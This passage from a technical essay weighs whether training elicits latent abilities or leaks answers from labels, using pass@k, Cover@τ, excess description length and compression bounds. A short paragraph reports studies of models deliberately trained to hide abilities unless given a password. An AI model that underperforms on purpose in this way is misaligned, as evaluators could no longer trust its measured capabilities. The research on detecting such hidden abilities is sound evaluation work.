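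Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain the base model's pass@k. They removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the pass@k curves kept a similar shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, too few problems to judge reliably how often guesses succeed there. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test, and the base model overtook the trained one there too.

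A simple response is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, so that flawed reasoning has fewer chances to reach a right answer by accident. But a small k makes pass@k unreliable as a ceiling on what the base model can do, because rare correct answers may not appear in so few samples.

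*Beyond Pass@k* instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. A random guess on AIME is right 0.1% of the time, so random guessing would almost never reach a threshold of τ = 5%.

Cover@τ doesn't help much on multiple-choice questions, which *INFUSER* leaves out of its pass@k comparison because guessing inflates the scores. With two options per question, as in the newer version of TruthfulQA, the threshold τ would need to be well above 50% to exclude guessing. Cover@τ would then measure which answer the model usually gives, and the model would fail a question if it knew the right answer but rarely chose it.

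## Counting the bits that training absorbs from labels

Pass@k compares the outputs of two models, and the results so far are compatible with both leakage and elicitation. Measuring how much information training takes from the labels is more direct. If a few bits produce a large improvement, the labels can't have supplied many separate answers.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how much information training can absorb by limiting how many parameters it can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with the rest frozen, recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This pattern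 held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 10 parameters hold 160 bits and 100 hold 1,600. Choosing the parameters at random adds no information about the task, whereas ITI used labels to choose its heads. ITI's shift and LoFiT's offsets contain between 4,096 and 12,288 numbers. If those numbers were as useful as randomly chosen weights, they would be enough to recover most of what full fine-tuning achieves.

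Recovering half the gap may take less information than one would expect, because a pretrained model can score badly just by answering in the wrong format. The parameter count also sets only an upper limit on the information stored. Ten 16-bit numbers can hold 160 bits, even if training puts only three bits of useful information into them.

### Code lengths before and after training

Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to estimate the amount actually absorbed. The calculation treats the model as a way of compressing the labels. Before the model trains on label y_i for question x_i, it gives that label some probability, and an ideal code based on these probabilities needs

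ℓ_i = −log₂ p(y_i | x_i, θ_{i−1}) bits,

where θ_{i−1} stands for the parameters after training on the previous labels. A label with a probability of one half costs one bit. One with a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 10% costs 3.3. The model then trains on the label, and the procedure moves on to the next. The sum of these code lengths is the prequential (predictive and sequential) description length:

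MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_n.

Training can continue with more passes over the same data, but only the first pass counts towards the sum. The last step is to measure L_test, the final model's average code length for new labels from the same distribution, and subtract what n such labels would cost:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test.

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training, leaving the extra bits needed to encode the labels while the model was still learning.

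Donoway and colleagues explain the sum with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice has the questions and labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model and training procedure, including the random seed. Alice encodes the first label using the model's probabilities, Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on it. They repeat this for every label, and her messages add up to MDL bits. Bob ends up with Alice's trained model although she never sent him any parameters, and further passes over the data require no more messages because he already has the labels.

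### An illustration with 300 truth labels

In an invented example, someone trains a steering vector on 300 truth labels, about as many as Li and colleagues had when they used 5% of TruthfulQA. The loss, meaning the average code length per label, starts at one bit, falls evenly to 0.65 bits over the first 40 labels, and then stays flat. At the end, the loss on new labels is also 0.65 bits.

- The first 40 labels cost an average of 0.825 bits, or 33 bits together.
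- The other 260 cost 0.65 bits each, or 169 bits together.
- MDL is therefore 202 bits, and 300 new labels would cost 195.

EDL is 202 − 195 = 7 bits, out of the 300 that the labels supplied.

A classifier that is right five times out of six, and always gives its choice a probability of 5/6, has an average loss of 0.65 bits. ITI's best probe is about that accurate. Seven bits can be enough for such an improvement because they can select one of 128 rules, and the selected rule then applies to any number of questions.

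Donoway and colleagues break down the total improvement in loss as

L₀ − L_final = (L₀ − L̄) + EDL/n,

where L₀ is the loss before training, L_final the loss after it, and L̄ the average loss during the first pass. They introduce this as an upper bound on the improvement. But the term in brackets isn't negative if training keeps reducing the loss, so EDL/n is actually a lower bound. In the illustration, EDL/n is 0.023 bits and the improvement is 0.35.

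EDL also depends on how fast the model learns. If the loss fell evenly over all 300 labels and ended at the same 0.65 bits, EDL would be 52.5 bits. A lower learning rate could produce this slower curve with the same labels and final performance. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing EDL between models or tasks.

They prove that EDL is never negative on average if no update raises the expected loss on new data. In that case, the expected loss before each update is at least as high as the final model's, and the average EDL is the sum of these differences. A very high learning rate or overfitting can violate the condition. Suppose the vector in the illustration trains for many more passes and its loss on new labels rises to 0.70 bits per label. MDL is still 202 bits, but encoding 300 new labels now takes 210 bits, so EDL is −8 bits.

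An EDL of seven bits would also be hard to measure. With the classifier described above, encoding a label takes 0.26 bits when the prediction is right and 2.58 when it is wrong. Over 300 labels, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 bits, roughly twice the EDL. Averaging over separate sets of labels would reduce this variation, but TruthfulQA's 5,918 pairs make only about 20 sets of 300, which would still leave an uncertainty of about three bits.

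### Random labels, decisive examples and rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain what EDL includes and leaves out. If the labels are coin tosses, a model can't predict a label it hasn't seen. Encoding 300 labels takes 300 bits, and each new label still takes one bit after training, so EDL is zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set. EDL would be negative if the model became overconfident on new questions after memorising.

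One example can be enough when training only has to specify what kind of answer the task requires. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three, one example specifies which to use. The vector that improved Gemini's accuracy by ten points after one update on one question may have worked this way.

Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so the limit of one bit per true-or-false label still holds on average. Donoway and colleagues therefore overstate a label's mutual information with the underlying rule when they write that it can be much larger than the label's entropy.

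What a model learns about rare inputs adds little to EDL. If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of questions, it reduces the average loss by πΔ. The three TruthfulQA categories that ask about a lesser-known namesake contain 46 of the 817 questions. A vector that saved one bit on each of those and changed nothing else would reduce the average loss by 0.056 bits, so the overall EDL could be small even with substantial leakage on a few questions.

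Format is a different problem, because much of the code length at the start of training may come from the model not knowing how the answers are laid out. The loss drops quickly once it learns this. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. This works when the answer is a boxed number, but it is harder for TruthfulQA, where an opening "No" is both part of the answer and a stylistic cue.

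### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows, because EDL for a single training set can't show whether the model already had the ability. When training elicits an existing ability, the first examples provide most of the useful information, so EDL per example falls as more are added. When training teaches something new, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model has to see several parts of the task before it can generalise.

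They model teaching with K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from its first example. If learning a concept reduces the loss on it by Δ bits and the examples are drawn at random, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

KΔ [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], where u = n/K.

With 100 concepts, EDL per example is about 0.05Δ after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30Δ after about 179, and falls to 0.10Δ after 1,000. The total approaches 100Δ, since there are only 100 concepts to learn.

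This pattern can mislead when the training set is small. In the illustration with 300 truth labels, if training stopped after one pass, EDL per example would rise until the 40th label and then fall. Someone with only 40 labels might conclude that the vector was learning something new, when the optimiser had only been slow to find an existing feature.

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The researchers report that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance, and that teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. In their preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a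 model trained on TinyStories. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. The researchers took a task that initially showed the signature of teaching and taught the model the underlying skill first, such as multiplication written with operators. Training on the original task then showed the signature of elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers gave the model the skill themselves, the change can't just reflect a difference between easy and hard tasks.

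They also compared small sets of trainable parameters with full fine-tuning. The small sets began to perform worse once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and about one bit per parameter for teaching. The teaching figure is similar to a separate estimate in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Kuratov and colleagues' crammed vectors held about 1.1 bits of random words per number.

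Truth vectors will nearly always score below one bit per parameter, whatever they contain. ITI's shift has 6,144 numbers, so 300 labels can provide at most 0.05 bits per number, and even all 5,918 labels provide less than one bit per number. A low value therefore isn't evidence of elicitation. The thresholds would be useful only if someone made the vector smaller until it did worse than full fine-tuning and measured EDL at that point.

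### Small updates to models with known abilities

Experiments on hidden abilities give some independent support for the idea that elicitation needs little data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on a few good demonstrations without the password recovered most of its programming ability. Recovery took a few hundred examples on MMLU, where each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits. A model can therefore have an ability that takes hundreds of labels to elicit when each label carries little information.

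Steering may also be a poor way to find such abilities. *The Elicitation Game* tested models with deliberately hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities but activation steering did not. The model may therefore still contain the correct answer even if a truth vector fails to improve its response.

The effect of a small update also depends on what the original model can do. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse, which suggests that the examples elicited an ability the smaller models lacked. The smaller models' validation loss still fell. EDL is calculated from losses, so it could show that a model absorbed useful information even if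 it solved no more problems.

Removing the labels is another way to estimate how much they matter. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes methods in which a model labels examples itself, uses those labels as examples for the next round, and keeps its predictions logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, repeated fine-tuning on such labels recovered 91–99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct ones. With about 30,000, correct labels had a clearer advantage, and the researchers think the larger runs taught the models something new.

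This makes elicitation more plausible for vectors fitted on a few thousand truth labels. But in ITI's comparison, contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, recovered only about a quarter of the gain. The models' self-generated labels could also contain patterns that help on one benchmark without correlating with truth in general.

### Compressed updates and the limit on memorisation

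If an update is small enough, it can't memorise much of a large training set, so high training accuracy has to carry over to new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this argument into a guarantee. "Non-vacuous" means that the guaranteed accuracy is high enough to be informative. For rewards of 0 or 1, their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training problems and samples, that

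A_new ≥ A_train − (1 + 1/√k) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

A_new is the expected accuracy on new problems from the same distribution, and A_train is the accuracy on the training problems. C is the compressed size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and k is the number of answers sampled for each problem. A larger update lowers the guarantee because it could hold more memorised information, and a larger training set raises the guarantee.

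The size of the final update matters, but not how it was produced. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a relatively large LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5 4B with reinforcement learning. They then used Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA method to train a much smaller update to imitate the adapted model, and rounded each of the update's numbers to one of five values (about 2.3 bits each). The compressed models kept 84–97% of the larger adapters' accuracy.

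They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with roughly 439,000 to 2.5 million training problems per domain. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's by 9–51% and came within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. For mathematics, the part of the penalty that depends on the update's size implies that the update holds several thousand bits, or about one bit for every 50 to 100 training problems, so it can't contain the answers to more than a small fraction of them.

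The general-knowledge problems are the closest to factual questions. There are 438,908 of them, from collections including MMLU, medical exams and legal tests, and a compressed update can't hold many of the facts they test either. As in Sinii and colleagues' experiments, though, part of the improvement over the base model may come from learning to put the answer in a marked box.

Zhu and colleagues write that their results show the base model gaining new capabilities. Donoway and colleagues would more naturally take such a small update as a sign of elicitation. The theorem supports neither reading, because it guarantees accuracy on new problems without establishing where the answers come from. It also applies only to problems from the same distribution as the training set, so the guarantee would also hold for an update that exploited a regularity shared by all the problems.

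TruthfulQA is too small for a useful bound of this kind. With half of it, about 408 questions, limiting the penalty to 20 percentage points at 95% confidence would require an update of at most about 32 bits, even for a deterministic model, where the factor involving k disappears. ITI's shift takes up about 98,000 bits uncompressed, so the theorem would guarantee nothing at that size. Testing the vector on held-out questions gives much better evidence that it generalises.

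### A pointer or a regularity

No published study appears to have calculated EDL for a steering vector. If the result were close to the seven bits in the illustration, the vector could not have learned many unrelated answers that help on new questions, because seven bits cover only three or four answers with four equally likely options each. But seven bits could select the model's truth feature from 128 internal features, or the rule "prefer answers that begin with a denial" from 128 stylistic rules.

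A few bits can produce a large improvement even in a model with no existing knowledge, since Zhong and colleagues' prompts could make a model with random weights give the most common answer every time. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures improvement in prediction, whether that improvement comes from understanding, memorisation or statistical patterns.

EDL has the opposite problem with memorised training answers, which it leaves out. Suppose the vector in the illustration then fits all 300 training labels perfectly, while its loss on new labels stays at 0.65 bits. EDL is still seven bits, but the training labels, which would otherwise take 195 bits to encode, now take none. This 195-bit saving equals n times the difference between the test loss and the training loss. It is a rough measure of memorisation that a researcher could report beside EDL. *Does Your Model Generalize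 or Memorize* describes a similar method for whole models, which compares the number of bits needed to encode the training examples using the trained model with the number needed using a stronger reference model.

Existing training logs might contain most of the data for such a calculation. Li and colleagues' averages have no training loss, so someone would have to recompute the vector after each label and choose which predictions to score. The calculation is easier for LoFiT and the Gemini vectors because DPO assigns a probability, σ(β m(v)), to the true answer in a pair being the better one. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives a code length for the label. Before training, v = 0 and m(v) = 0, so the first label takes exactly one bit to encode.

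In DPO, m(v) measures how far the vector has moved the model from its original preferences, so every pair starts at one bit even if the unsteered model already strongly prefers the true answer. EDL could therefore count knowledge the model was already using as information absorbed from the labels. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and note that preference optimisation needs further work. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher could avoid the problem by scoring the labels with the steered model's actual probabilities for the options, since a label the unsteered model already predicted well would then take few bits to encode from the start.
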